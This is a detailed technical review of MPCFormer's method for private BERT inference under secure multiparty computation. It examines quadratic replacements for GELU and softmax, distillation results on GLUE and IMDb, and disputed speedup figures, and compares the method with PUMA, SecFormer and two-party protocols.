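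Li and colleagues found that masking filler tokens with a large negative number breaks 2Quad, because squaring makes that number large and positive. If the mask adds −10,000 to a filler token's score of 0, the shifted square is (−9,995)², or about 100 million. The shifted squares of the four real tokens in the example total 126, so the filler token gets almost all the weight.

To fix this, they apply the mask by multiplication. Each squared score is multiplied by 1 if the token is real and by 0 if it is filler, before the parties add up the row:

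weightᵢ = mᵢ(xᵢ + c)² / Σⱼ mⱼ(xⱼ + c)²

The fix does not change what the mask means, because this formula gives the same weights as adding minus infinity when exponentials replace the squares. If both parties know how long the text is, the mask is public and the extra multiplication needs no communication. 2ReLU doesn't have this problem, since ReLU already turns negative numbers into zero.

*THE-X* (2022), which runs Transformers under homomorphic encryption, had the same problem with a different softmax replacement. That replacement multiplies each score by the output of a small trained network, so a score of minus infinity makes the result infinite too.

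### How close does the replacement have to be?

The earlier systems mostly tried to stay close to the original function. Chou and colleagues chose their quadratics by worst-case error, and *THE-X* trained its network to reproduce softmax on random inputs between −3 and 3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that 2Quad's values differ greatly from softmax's, and that this goes against the view that similar values are crucial to performance.

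Earlier evidence for that view was mixed. Chou and colleagues also fitted a quadratic to Swish, a smooth function much like GELU. The fit was closer than for ReLU but did not help on CIFAR-10, where the Swish quadratic scored 75.66% and the ReLU quadratic 75.99%. Plain x², which they did not fit to anything, scored only 59.88%, so the shape of the function does matter to some extent.

Tests on image-classifying Transformers are consistent with this. In *MPCViT* (2022), softmax attention scored 92.69%, the ReLU version 92.31% and 2Quad 91.86%. The functions that follow softmax more closely in the example above scored higher, but all three scores are within one percentage point.

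One explanation is that attention only needs weights that are never negative, add up to one and rise with the score, not the exact values of softmax. 2Quad provides such weights as long as the scores stay above −5.

The weights of a trained model are tuned to softmax, so if the provider only swapped in 2Quad, the model would spread its attention almost evenly in places where the original focused on one token. Yet after distillation, the version with both Quad and 2Quad scores 93.9% on a test of film reviews, compared with 94.1% for the original. Li and colleagues credit distillation with closing the gap.

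## Why does the altered model need distillation, and what does it recover?

The simplest way to repair a model with replaced functions is to fine-tune it again on the labelled examples for its task, as Chou and colleagues did with their convolutional networks. Li and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with Quad and 2Quad, but the model remained much less accurate than the original. On IMDb, a film-review test, the original scored 94.1%, the fine-tuned copy 87.3% and the distilled copy 93.9%. On eight of the nine tasks in the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, the original averaged 82.8, the fine-tuned copy 60.9 and the distilled copy 80.3.

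### Why labels are not enough

Li and colleagues say fine-tuning fails because quadratic functions make gradients explode and because most task datasets are too small to retrain an altered Transformer on labels alone.

A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if one weight changed slightly. Training computes the gradients in early layers by working backwards from the error at the output, multiplying by the slope of each function along the way. GELU's slope never exceeds about 1.13. Quad's slope at input x is 0.25x + 0.25, which is 2.75 at x = 10 and 25.25 at x = 100. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers contributed a slope of 2.75 and nothing else shrank the gradient, it would grow about 187,000-fold. An oversized gradient moves the weights too far, which can make Quad's inputs larger at the next step and its slope even steeper.

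This problem is well known in image classifiers. *SoK* (2021), a review of deep learning under homomorphic encryption, attributes the difficulty of training with polynomials to their unbounded slopes. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), which introduced the PILLAR training method, traced the problem in a three-layer network whose activation function was a degree-four polynomial that resembled ReLU only between −5 and 5. Once inputs left that range, the outputs and gradients became very large, and one training step later the values were no longer valid numbers. According to the same paper, naively replacing ReLU with a polynomial makes every weight infinite within a few epochs, or passes through the training data.

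BERT first learns about language from a very large body of unlabelled text, which is called pre-training, and is then fine-tuned on a much smaller labelled dataset. Li and colleagues assume that the provider downloads the pre-trained weights and has only the task dataset. For RTE, the smallest GLUE task they tested, that dataset contains about 2,500 pairs of texts, each labelled yes or no for whether the first implies the second. If the new functions damage what the model learned in pre-training, these labels contain little information about how to restore it.

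Distillation gives the student far more information about what it should compute than one label does. For a single text of 128 tokens, BERT-base produces about 2.4 million attention scores and 1.2 million hidden-state values (the numbers in its layers' output vectors), though many of these are redundant. With a target at every layer, the early layers can also learn from errors measured nearby, instead of relying only on a gradient that has passed back through the whole network.

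### How the training works

The procedure follows *TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019), which used distillation to shrink BERT. The student starts with the teacher's weights. The provider runs the same training texts through both models and adjusts the student to reduce the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the two models' values. If the teacher's values are 1.0 and 0 and the student's are 0.9 and 0.2, the MSE is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025.

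The comparison covers four kinds of values: the token vectors E from the embedding layer, the attention matrix A in each layer, the hidden states H after each layer, and the final outputs z. Training has two stages. In the form that Jiao and colleagues use for the first stage, with S for the student, T for the teacher and l for the layer, the student minimizes

MSE(Eˢ, Eᵀ) + Σₗ [MSE(Aₗˢ, Aₗᵀ) + MSE(Hₗˢ, Hₗᵀ)]

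The second stage minimizes MSE(zˢ, zᵀ). This order makes sense because the model computes its output from the final hidden states, so those should be roughly right first. Li and colleagues ran the first stage for anywhere from five epochs on the largest datasets to 50 on several of the small ones, and the second stage for five. Neither formula includes the true labels, so the student learns about them only through the teacher.

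Jiao and colleagues had a harder distillation problem than MPCFormer, because their smallest student had four layers and 14.5 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 12 layers and 109 million. They had to decide which teacher layer each student layer should imitate, and train an extra matrix to convert the student's shorter vectors to the teacher's length. MPCFormer's student has the same shape as its teacher, so each number in one model has a direct counterpart in the other. MPCFormer also uses only the task dataset, whereas Jiao and colleagues first distilled on English Wikipedia, then made 20 altered copies of each task example by swapping words for likely substitutes.

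Li and colleagues do not specify whether the student matches the teacher's attention scores, before softmax, or its attention weights. Jiao and colleagues matched the scores because training then converged faster and gave better results. If Li and colleagues do the same, the student would have to compromise between matching the scores and matching the hidden states. Given exactly the teacher's scores, 2Quad would produce flatter weights than softmax does, so the hidden states would generally differ from the teacher's.

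### Where the accuracy returns, and where it doesn't

The GLUE average doesn't fully summarize the results. The table gives scores for BERT-base with Quad and 2Quad on seven of the eight GLUE tasks that Li and colleagues used. Scores for STS-B and CoLA are correlations multiplied by 100. MRPC uses the F1 score, which combines the share of true paraphrases found with the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct. The other tasks use accuracy.

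| Task | Training examples | Original | Distilled | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 393,000 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 70.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 91.7 | 90.6 | 69.8 |
| SST-2 (is a film comment positive?) | 67,000 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 0 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 5,700 | 89.1 | 80.3 | 36.1 |
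| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,500 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 81.2 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,500 | 69.7 | 64.9 | 52.7 |

On the three tasks with more than 60,000 examples, the distilled model scores within about one point of the original. On smaller tasks, it loses 4.8 points on RTE, 5.2 on CoLA and 8.8 on STS-B. Dataset size doesn't fully explain these losses, since the model loses only 1.6 points on MRPC, which has fewer examples than STS-B. Replacing softmax with 2ReLU instead of 2Quad raises the distilled model's STS-B score to 85.7, which recovers more than half of the loss on that task.

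With aggressive replacements, the model loses 53 points on STS-B without distillation and 8.8 points with it. The survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues cites the 8.8-point loss as an example of the harm done by such replacements and adds that distillation can recover losses like this, but the 8.8-point figure was measured after distillation.

Some of the scores in the last column are worse than they look. On RTE, every model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on labels alone with Quad in place scored exactly 52.7, whichever version of BERT they started from. Each model probably gave the same answer to every example, since 52.7% is the share of the more common answer. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 on CoLA's measure. On MRPC, about 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase gives an F1 score of 81. The 81.2 in the table therefore probably comes from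 a model that learned nothing useful about paraphrases.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on two other models. RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base but had more pre-training. Its original average over MNLI, QNLI and RTE was 85.8. With Quad and 2Quad, it scored 84.5 after distillation and 70.0 when trained on labels alone. BERT-large, which has 24 layers, scored 84.6 on the same tasks after distillation, against 85.3 originally, but with the slower 2ReLU instead of 2Quad. In the later *SecFormer* tests, BERT-large with Quad and 2Quad did far worse even after distillation. On IMDb, Li and colleagues report 95.0% for the original BERT-large and 94.5% for the distilled version. Their GLUE results for these two models omit CoLA and STS-B, the two tasks on which BERT-base lost the most, so the small average losses may not hold across all of GLUE.

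### How much the starting weights and the data matter

The student starts with the teacher's weights, which were tuned for different functions. To test whether this helps, Li and colleagues also distilled a student that started from random weights, and trained it for ten times as many epochs.

| Task | Started from teacher's weights | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 90.6 | 90.6 |
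| SST-2 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| STS-B | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| MRPC | 88.7 | 81.2 |
| RTE | 64.9 | 58.5 |

With 108,000 examples, the starting weights made no difference, because the student could learn everything it needed from the teacher's internal states. With a few thousand examples, it could not learn enough this way, and on MRPC it scored the same as a model that always gives one answer. The STS-B score of 80.8 differs slightly from the 80.3 in the main results, and Li and colleagues do not explain why, but the difference does not change this pattern.

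The QNLI result is the paper's strongest evidence that distillation transfers knowledge. Two models with the same replaced functions started from random weights. The one trained only on QNLI's labels scored 59.8, while the one trained by distillation on the same dataset scored 90.6.

Li and colleagues then reduced the number of training examples and found that about 5% of the small datasets, RTE and MRPC, and 2% of the medium ones, QNLI and SST-2, were enough to train a good student. That is roughly 125 examples for RTE and 2,200 for QNLI. They report these results as a fraction of the score with the full dataset, which makes the results on the small tasks look better than they should. A model that always gives the same answer would already reach 81% of the full score on RTE and 92% on MRPC, but only about 55% on QNLI, so the finding is more convincing for the medium datasets. These students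 also started from the teacher's weights, which carry over much of what BERT learned in pre-training.

### Does the evidence support the explanation?

Li and colleagues also tested the replacements separately and in combination. The table gives scores on IMDb and average scores on three GLUE tasks: QNLI, CoLA and RTE. All students started from the teacher's weights.

| Functions replaced | IMDb, labels only | IMDb, distilled | GLUE tasks, labels only | GLUE tasks, distilled |
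|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.1 | | 73.1 | |
| GELU by Quad | 87.5 | 94.0 | 43.0 | 72.6 |
| Softmax by 2ReLU | 93.8 | 94.0 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Softmax by 2Quad | 90.6 | 94.0 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Both, by Quad and 2ReLU | 86.8 | 94.0 | 48.2 | 69.8 |
| Both, by Quad and 2Quad | 87.3 | 93.9 | 40.8 | 68.4 |

When training uses labels alone, Quad causes most of the performance loss. Distillation adds only 0.2 points on both measures to a model with 2ReLU and the original GELU. The 2Quad model does nearly as well on the GLUE tasks, although its attention weights are much flatter than softmax's. *SecFormer* shows the same pattern over five GLUE tasks. Without distillation, the average was 75.9 with 2Quad alone and 48.0 with both quadratics, compared with 79.7 for the original model.

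This fits the gradient explanation. Both 2ReLU and 2Quad divide by the row's total, so the attention weights stay between 0 and 1 however large the scores become, while Quad's output has no such limit. The results for BERT-large also fit, because exploding gradients should be worse in a deeper network. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on IMDb's labels, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, if it started from the teacher's weights, and 87.1% if it started from random weights.

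The explanation that the dataset is too small needs some qualification, because MNLI is small only in comparison with the text used to pre-train BERT. It has 393,000 labelled examples, and the model trained on its labels alone still scored 14 points below the distilled one.

After Quad replaces GELU, fine-tuning on labels leaves the model about as good as one that had no pre-training. Models with Quad that start from the teacher's weights and train on labels get between 86.8% and 87.5% on IMDb, and between 40.8 and 48.2 on the three GLUE tasks. BERT-base with 2ReLU and the original GELU trains well from the teacher's weights, but when it starts from random weights, it gets similar scores of 86.1% on IMDb and 39.6 on the GLUE tasks. This suggests that distillation mainly recovers what the original model learned in pre-training.

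With distillation, 2Quad lowers the score on the GLUE tasks more than Quad does, the reverse of their order without it. Quad alone lowers the score by 0.5 points and 2Quad alone by 2.1. Using both lowers it by 4.7 points, more than the two separate losses combined. That figure may be slightly too high, because the separate scores for the distilled model on these three tasks average 69.4, not 68.4. Even so, distillation compensates well for one replaced function and less well for two.

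### What the experiments leave open

Li and colleagues tuned the models trained on labels much more than the distilled ones, searching through many learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. But they report no measurements of the gradients, so their results are consistent with exploding gradients but don't show that the gradients exploded. They also don't report trying Delphi's remedies, such as capping the gradients, which might close some of the gap without distillation.

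The MPCFormer paper also did not test how much each of the four distillation targets contributes. Jiao and colleagues did this for TinyBERT by removing one target at a time and averaging the scores on MNLI, MRPC and CoLA. The average fell from 75.6 with the full method to 74.1 without the embedding target, 73.5 without the output, 72.9 without the hidden states and 71.0 without the attention matrices. Without both the hidden states and the attention matrices, it fell to 56.3. Jiao and colleagues attributed this last drop to a poor starting point, since the student's layers then received no training on Wikipedia. MPCFormer's student starts from the teacher's weights, so it might depend less on these targets.

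Research on image classifiers shows that distillation does not always need internal targets. In *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with a degree-four polynomial that is accurate between −7 and 7. They added a training penalty for inputs near or beyond those limits, which kept training stable but reduced accuracy, for example from 75.8% to 70.5% for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. They then started the student from the ReLU model's weights and trained it to match that model's outputs as well as the labels, and accuracy returned to 75.8%. In that method, the penalty stabilizes training and distillation provides information about the task. MPCFormer relies on distillation for both, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

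Imitating internal states does not guarantee stability either. *Sisyphus* describes an earlier attempt on image classifiers with x² in place of ReLU. The researchers trained the first layer to match the ReLU network's first layer, froze it, added the second layer, and so on. This worked for networks of up to 11 layers, although an 11-layer network scored 82.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.5% for the ReLU network. In an 18-layer network, small errors in the early layers grew from layer to layer until training failed. Rescaling each layer's values to a fixed range made training stable, but the values grew again at inference, when the network used stored estimates of the minimum and maximum instead of the true ones.

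BERT may avoid this problem because MPCFormer keeps LayerNorm, which rescales every vector by its true mean and standard deviation in both training and inference. This may be why distillation works on 12 layers and sometimes on 24. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Later systems have adopted the method without settling these questions. In *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it for a small encoder that helps choose which language model should answer a query. They replace GELU with ReLU and softmax with 2ReLU, then train the encoder on a mixture of distillation and the routing task. On one benchmark, the private version scores 0.538 for balancing quality and cost, compared with 0.539 for the original. They do not report a version without distillation, and BERT-base with 2ReLU and GELU did almost as well without it, so their result does not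 show how much distillation contributed.

Because MPCFormer's student is as large as its teacher, distillation does not reduce the work of computing the matrix products. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave smaller students to future work. TinyBERT's results suggest that smaller students are feasible. Its four-layer student is 7.5 times smaller than BERT-base and averages 77.0 on GLUE, compared with 79.5 for its teacher. However, TinyBERT keeps the original softmax and trains on far more text than MPCFormer.

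## How much of the reported speedup survives closer measurement?

Li and colleagues report that BERT-base runs 5.26 times faster under MPC when Quad and 2Quad replace GELU and softmax. However, their timing seems to have left out most of the time spent on LayerNorm. *SecFormer* reports a speedup of about 3.8 times in a later test that included it.

### The reported speedups

Li and colleagues timed the replacements on CrypTen with two Amazon cloud machines, as in the 59-second run. Each had a V100 GPU, and Amazon placed them close together to guarantee the 10-gigabit link. The two parties do nearly the same work, so the paper reports only the provider's times.

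| Functions replaced | Speedup on IMDb (512 tokens) | Implied time on IMDb (s) | Speedup on GLUE (128 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 59.0 | 1 |
| GELU by Quad | 1.24 | 47.6 | 1.13 |
| Softmax by 2ReLU | 1.76 | 33.5 | 1.40 |
| Both, by Quad and 2ReLU | 2.61 | 22.6 | 1.93 |
| Softmax by 2Quad | 2.65 | 22.3 | 1.55 |
| Both, by Quad and 2Quad | 5.26 | 11.2 | 2.20 |

The implied times are 59.0 seconds divided by each speedup, on the assumption that the 59-second run was the baseline for IMDb.

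The 5.26× speedup applies to texts of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts. Softmax takes a smaller share of the time on 128-token texts, so replacing it saves less. The trade-off between speed and accuracy is therefore much better on IMDb, where a 5.26× speedup lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, than on GLUE, where a 2.2× speedup lowers it by 2.5 points.

Other models gave similar results. RoBERTa-base ran 2.1 times faster on GLUE. BERT-large ran 2.0 times faster on GLUE with Quad and 2ReLU, and 5.9 times faster on IMDb.

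### Why one replacement is not enough

Softmax took 40.0 of the 59.0 seconds and GELU took 11.0. If their replacements took no time, the other operations would still need 8.0 seconds, so by Amdahl's law the speedup could not exceed 59/8, or about 7.4.

The same calculation gives a limit on the speedup from replacing each function alone. Removing GELU entirely would leave 48 seconds, a speedup of 1.23. Quad's reported speedup of 1.24 is slightly above that limit, presumably because of rounding or timing noise. Removing softmax entirely would leave 19 seconds, a speedup of 3.1. 2Quad reaches 2.65 because it still takes about 3 seconds, and 2ReLU reaches only 1.76 because it takes about 14.5 seconds.

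Quad saves about 11 seconds whether or not the provider also replaces softmax, but that saving is a larger share of the shorter run. On its own, Quad cuts the run by about a fifth, from 59.0 to 47.6 seconds. Once 2Quad has replaced softmax, Quad cuts the run by about half, from 22.3 to 11.2 seconds.

The savings are less consistent on GLUE. Quad alone removes 11.5% of the time and 2Quad alone removes 35.5%. Together they should remove 47%, for a speedup of 1.9, but the reported speedup is 2.2. The paper's text doesn't explain the difference, so the GLUE speedups are probably less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

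### The dispute over LayerNorm

In the time breakdown by Li and colleagues, everything other than softmax, GELU and matrix products took 0.5 seconds. That seems too little, because LayerNorm needs an inverse square root for every vector, an operation that takes 18 rounds in CrypTen.

Dong and colleagues offered an explanation in their paper on PUMA, which closely approximates the original functions and needs no retraining. They reran MPCFormer's code and reported that it does not support LayerNorm under MPC and instead estimates the cost by running batch normalization.

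LayerNorm takes much more work than batch normalization, though the two operations look alike. After training, batch normalization uses a stored mean and standard deviation, which the parties can treat as part of the model's weights. Normalizing each number then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. LayerNorm computes a new mean and standard deviation from every vector it receives, so the parties can't prepare them in advance.

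To test whether the substitution affects accuracy, Dong and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with batch normalization in an ordinary BERT-base, without cryptography. Its score on CoLA, a grammar task, fell from 0.616 to −0.020, no better than guessing.

MPCFormer's accuracy scores appear to come from a model with LayerNorm, and its speedups from a model without it. Li and colleagues trained and evaluated their students with a standard software library, separately from the CrypTen timings, and nothing in their method replaces LayerNorm in those students. Dong and colleagues' result therefore doesn't undermine the accuracy scores. It also doesn't show that a Transformer with batch normalization can't work, since they describe no retraining after the swap.

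Dong and colleagues report that the CrypTen version also can't load a trained Transformer, so they could not measure MPCFormer's accuracy under MPC, where rounding and approximate division could introduce further errors. Loading trained weights shouldn't change the timings, because the parties carry out the same operations whatever the weights are.

Another objection is that MPCFormer requires the user's machine to build, for each token, the vector of zeros with a single 1 that selects the token's row in the table of word vectors. An ordinary Transformer does this inside the model, so a developer has to move the step into the user's software. Dong and colleagues call this a possible obstacle to deployment.

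This objection is weaker. The user already knows the tokens, so building the vector on their own machine reveals nothing and takes very little work. PUMA instead has the computing parties build the vector under MPC, which adds overhead. On GPT-2, a small text-generating model, with a 64-token input, PUMA sent 7.8 gigabytes and MPCFormer's code sent 7.3.

Dong and colleagues also describe PUMA as about twice as fast as MPCFormer, but that comparison is of little use for checking the 5.26-fold speedup. They ran MPCFormer's code without the quadratic replacements, because those need retraining and PUMA doesn't, so they compared PUMA with the slow functions that MPCFormer was designed to replace. On a 128-token text, BERT-base took 55.3 seconds with that code and 33.9 seconds with PUMA.

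### The same test with LayerNorm included

*SecFormer* comes closest to directly checking the reported 5.26× speedup. Its tests also used V100 machines, CrypTen and BERT-base with 512 tokens, but with a third machine to supply the random numbers. The times are in seconds, averaged over ten runs.

| Part of the model | Original functions | Quad and 2Quad |
|---|---|---|
| GELU or Quad | 16.5 | 0.4 |
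| Softmax or 2Quad | 37.3 | 3.1 |
| LayerNorm | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Everything else | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Total | 71.1 | 18.6 |

The speedup is 71.1/18.6, or about 3.8. The four parts in the first column add up to only 69.7 seconds, which would give a speedup of 3.7. LayerNorm accounts for 9% of the original run and 35% of the faster one, because the replacements remove most of the other work.

If LayerNorm takes 6.5 seconds in both versions, adding it to the original figures, which omitted it, raises the baseline from 59.0 to 65.5 seconds and the MPCFormer run from 11.2 to 17.7, for a speedup of 3.7. This speedup is calculated from two experiments, not measured, but it suggests that LayerNorm explains most of the gap between 5.26 and 3.8. Including LayerNorm also lowers the limit on the speedup that replacing softmax and GELU can achieve, from 7.4 to about 4.5, which is below the reported 5.26.

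The slower combinations lose less of their speedup. By the same calculation, the speedup from replacing GELU alone falls from 1.24 to 1.21, and the speedup from Quad with 2ReLU falls from 2.61 to 2.25.

The GLUE figure probably needs a correction too. If LayerNorm added the same 11% to the baseline as it does at 512 tokens, the figure would fall from 2.2 to about 2.0. It may be even lower, because LayerNorm needs the same number of rounds for short and long texts, while the rest of the run is shorter for short texts.

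*SecFormer* reports that inference time for BERT-large fell from 140.0 to 37.8 seconds, a 3.7-fold speedup, compared with the 5.9-fold speedup that Li and colleagues reported. Few providers would want to use the faster version, though, because its accuracy is low.

Li and colleagues don't appear to have answered the objection publicly. As of July 2024, the latest change to the code repository was on 12 June 2023, six weeks before Dong and colleagues posted their paper on 24 July. A copy of the project's description page from January 2025 still gives the speedup as 5.26 and doesn't mention LayerNorm.

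### Work before the input arrives

Even the corrected figure covers only part of the time needed to produce a private answer. Li and colleagues say the Beaver triples are generated offline, and their time breakdown doesn't include generating or delivering them. They also don't report how long generating the triples takes without a dealer.

In one secure multiplication, the parties exchange 256 bits and use up 384 bits of prepared random shares, because each party needs a 64-bit share of a, b and c. The random numbers for a run therefore take up at least as much space as the messages for its multiplications. The dealer can avoid sending most of the random numbers if the parties generate their shares from seeds, but it still has to compute the products.

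The replacements also reduce this offline work, since fewer multiplications and comparisons need fewer random numbers. They don't reduce the offline work for matrix products, because for every text the dealer must still multiply random matrices of the same sizes as the model's matrices.

Reports in this field often leave out part of the computation. In the audit by Das and colleagues, 42 of the 62 systems reported resource use for the whole computation, 11 only for the online phase, and nine for the offline phase or some narrower part. Das and colleagues also found that every system's main speedup came with some change other than a better protocol, such as a different model, different hardware or a different way of counting resource use. MPCFormer's method is to change the model, so its speedup is only meaningful alongside its accuracy scores.

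### Slower networks and better baselines

Li and colleagues tested only a fast link between neighbouring machines, and they list the use of a single MPC system as a limitation. A slower network could make the speedup larger or smaller, depending on whether bandwidth or delay limits the speed.

The replacements help more when bandwidth is the bottleneck. The traffic figures in *SecFormer* add up to 82.9 gigabytes for the original BERT-base and 6.5 gigabytes for the version with Quad and 2Quad, a 13-fold reduction. Over a 100-megabit connection, sending that data would take about 111 minutes for the original and nine minutes for the faster version. The speedup would be much larger than 3.8, but nine minutes is still a long time to classify a film review.

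The replacements help less when network delay is the main problem, because they reduce the number of communication rounds far less than the amount of data. Softmax takes 117 rounds per layer and 2Quad takes 38. Each layer also has two LayerNorms, which together need at least 36 rounds in either version, and Quad adds one round in the faster model. Counting only these operations, the rounds per layer fall from 153 to 75. With a delay of 0.2 seconds per round, as between distant continents, the total wait over 12 layers would fall from about six minutes to three. For short texts on such a link, the speedup would be close to 2.

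The speedup also depends on the baseline, and the 59 seconds came from the version of CrypTen available in 2022. 2Quad gets much of its advantage from avoiding the search for each row's largest score. That search takes a smaller share of the time in the optimized version that Huang and colleagues used, so 2Quad's speedup over that version would probably be smaller.

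## Can better protocols make distillation unnecessary?

MPCFormer needs distillation only because Quad and 2Quad damage the trained model. Other researchers have kept the trained weights and looked for faster ways to compute the original softmax and GELU on secret shares. On BERT, the resulting systems come very close to the original accuracy without retraining. It is harder to say how much speed they give up.

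### The case against retraining

Dong and colleagues, who built PUMA, argue that a provider with little data may be unable to retrain, and that retraining may give a worse model even with enough data. They cite evidence that fine-tuning can distort what a model learned in pre-training and make it less accurate on data unlike its training set.

The shortage of data matters less for classifiers like the ones MPCFormer was tested on, because a provider that fine-tuned BERT for a task already has the data that distillation uses. It is a bigger problem for a provider that downloaded a finished model, or whose model has to handle many tasks. Such a provider would also have to distil again after every update.

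The evidence about distorted features comes from ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't transfer directly to distillation. But distillation matches the student to the teacher only on the training texts. Li and colleagues tested each student on the task it was trained for, so their scores don't show how closely the student matches the teacher on unfamiliar text. By contrast, an accurate approximation of GELU has the same small error whatever the text is about.

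### GELU in four pieces

Most earlier protocols compute GELU as a chain of smaller functions and approximate each one. Dong and colleagues approximate the whole function at once. GELU is almost 0 below −4 and almost equal to x above 3, so only the inputs in between need a curve:

| Input | PUMA's output |
|---|---|
| x < −4 | 0 |
| −4 ≤ x < −1.95 | −0.0110x³ − 0.1181x² − 0.4223x − 0.5054 |
| −1.95 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 0.0018x⁶ − 0.0377x⁴ + 0.3603x² + 0.5x + 0.0085 |
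| x > 3 | x |

The sixth-degree polynomial has only one odd-power term, 0.5x, because GELU(x) equals x/2 plus an even function, which even powers alone can approximate.

Dong and colleagues report a maximum error below 0.0141 and an average error below 0.0017 for PUMA's approximation of GELU, though their printed coefficients give a slightly larger error, about 0.02, at x = 3. At x = −3, PUMA gives −0.003, compared with −0.004 for GELU and 0.875 for Quad.

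The parties must not learn which piece applies, since that would reveal roughly how large x is. They compare x with −4, −1.95 and 3, which gives three shared bits. They XOR these bits, which needs no communication, to get one bit for each of the three non-zero pieces, and at most one of these bits is 1. They then compute both polynomials for every input, multiply each piece by its bit and add the results. For x = 1, only the bit for the sixth-degree polynomial is 1, so the sum is 0.833, close to the true value of 0.841.

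The three comparisons are the expensive part. At CrypTen's rates they need 10,368 bits per input, while Quad's single squaring needs 128.

### A shorter exponential

Like CrypTen's softmax, PUMA's first subtracts the row's largest score from every score. The parties also subtract 0.000001, which makes every exponent strictly negative, and then compute

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/32)³² for −14 ≤ x ≤ 0, and 0 for x < −14

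Since 32 is 2⁵, this takes five squarings instead of CrypTen's eight, but it is less accurate. For x = −2, it gives 0.9375³², or about 0.127, while CrypTen's formula gives 0.134 and the true value is 0.135.

The cut-off at −14 prevents the errors that CrypTen's formula makes at extreme inputs. Without it, a score 64 below the row's largest would get as much weight as the largest. Setting the exponential to zero below the cut-off loses no accuracy, because e⁻¹⁴ is smaller than the smallest positive number PUMA can represent with its 18 fractional bits. The cut-off requires one more comparison per score.

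Finally, the parties compute one reciprocal per row, as in CrypTen, and multiply every exponential by it instead of dividing separately for each score.

### What PUMA achieves on BERT

Dong and colleagues ran PUMA on three tasks that Li and colleagues had also used. The table compares the losses in score on BERT-base, with CoLA's correlation multiplied by 100. The original scores differ because the two groups used different fine-tuned models.

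| Task | Original | PUMA | Original | MPCFormer with Quad and 2Quad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 61.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 52.6 |
| RTE | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 64.9 |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 90.6 |

On RoBERTa-base and BERT-large, the largest difference between PUMA and the original model was 1.1 points, for RoBERTa on CoLA. BERT-large lost 0.8 points on RTE, or about two of the 277 test examples. PUMA therefore preserves accuracy without any training, even on the 24-layer BERT-large. MPCFormer's replacements, Quad and 2Quad, do much worse at that depth. In *SecFormer*'s tests, BERT-large with both replacements averaged 56.1 over five GLUE tasks even after distillation, compared with 82.1 for the original.

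On 128-token texts, PUMA took 33.9 seconds for BERT-base and 73.7 for BERT-large, against 55.3 and 141.2 for MPCFormer's code. These results are harder to interpret because MPCFormer's code ran without the quadratic replacements. PUMA's three parties each had a server with 32 virtual processors and no GPU, connected at about 5 gigabits per second. For BERT-base, PUMA sent 10.8 gigabytes and MPCFormer's code sent 12.1. The extra 1.3 gigabytes would take about two seconds to send on that network, so most of the gain must have come from fewer rounds and less local work.

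Li and colleagues reported a 2.2-fold speedup from Quad and 2Quad on texts of this length. If the same factor applied to the 55.3 seconds, MPCFormer would take about 25 seconds, less than PUMA takes. This estimate is rough because the factor comes from GPU machines and leaves out LayerNorm.

### The same method on CrypTen

*SecFormer* compares the two approaches on a 512-token text with BERT-base, using a version of PUMA's functions rewritten for CrypTen. PUMA's method took 69.7 seconds and MPCFormer's replacements took 18.6. The original CrypTen functions took 71.1, so PUMA's method saved only 1.4 seconds on this library.

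PUMA's LayerNorm was faster than CrypTen's, taking 2.3 seconds instead of 6.6. But its softmax was slower, taking 42.2 seconds instead of 37.3, and sent 67.8 gigabytes instead of 50.3. Nearly all of the extra data comes from the cut-off, which requires one more comparison for each of the 37.7 million scores, or 16.3 gigabytes in total.

GELU used 28.689 gigabytes of traffic both with PUMA's method and with the original functions. This is 12,160 bits per input, the amount that three comparisons and seven multiplications need. The run labelled as the original CrypTen therefore probably used PUMA's GELU too, which would also explain why its traffic was nearly twice the 14.8 gigabytes that Li and colleagues measured.

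This test is unfavourable to PUMA, which was designed for a different library, SecretFlow-SPU, and for three parties using replicated secret sharing. PUMA uses many comparisons, and each one takes seven rounds on CrypTen. *SecFormer* acknowledges that CrypTen doesn't have the most advanced protocols. A fair test would run Quad and 2Quad in SecretFlow-SPU, but neither group did this. Quad and 2Quad should still be faster than PUMA's functions on any library because they need no comparisons, though the size of the advantage is unknown.

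### Client and server alone

Iron (2022), BOLT (2024) and BumbleBee (2025) involve only the client and the server, whereas PUMA needs a third computer and CrypTen needs a dealer. All three assume semi-honest parties, multiply matrices under homomorphic encryption and use secret shares for softmax, GELU and LayerNorm.

The two parties multiply a shared vector by the server's weights using much the same exchange that makes Beaver triples without a dealer. The client sends its share encrypted, and the server adds its own share, multiplies by the weights and returns the masked result. Attention also multiplies Q by K, which both depend on the user's text. In Iron, Hao and colleagues expand this product into four terms. Each party computes one term alone, and they compute the other two together under encryption.

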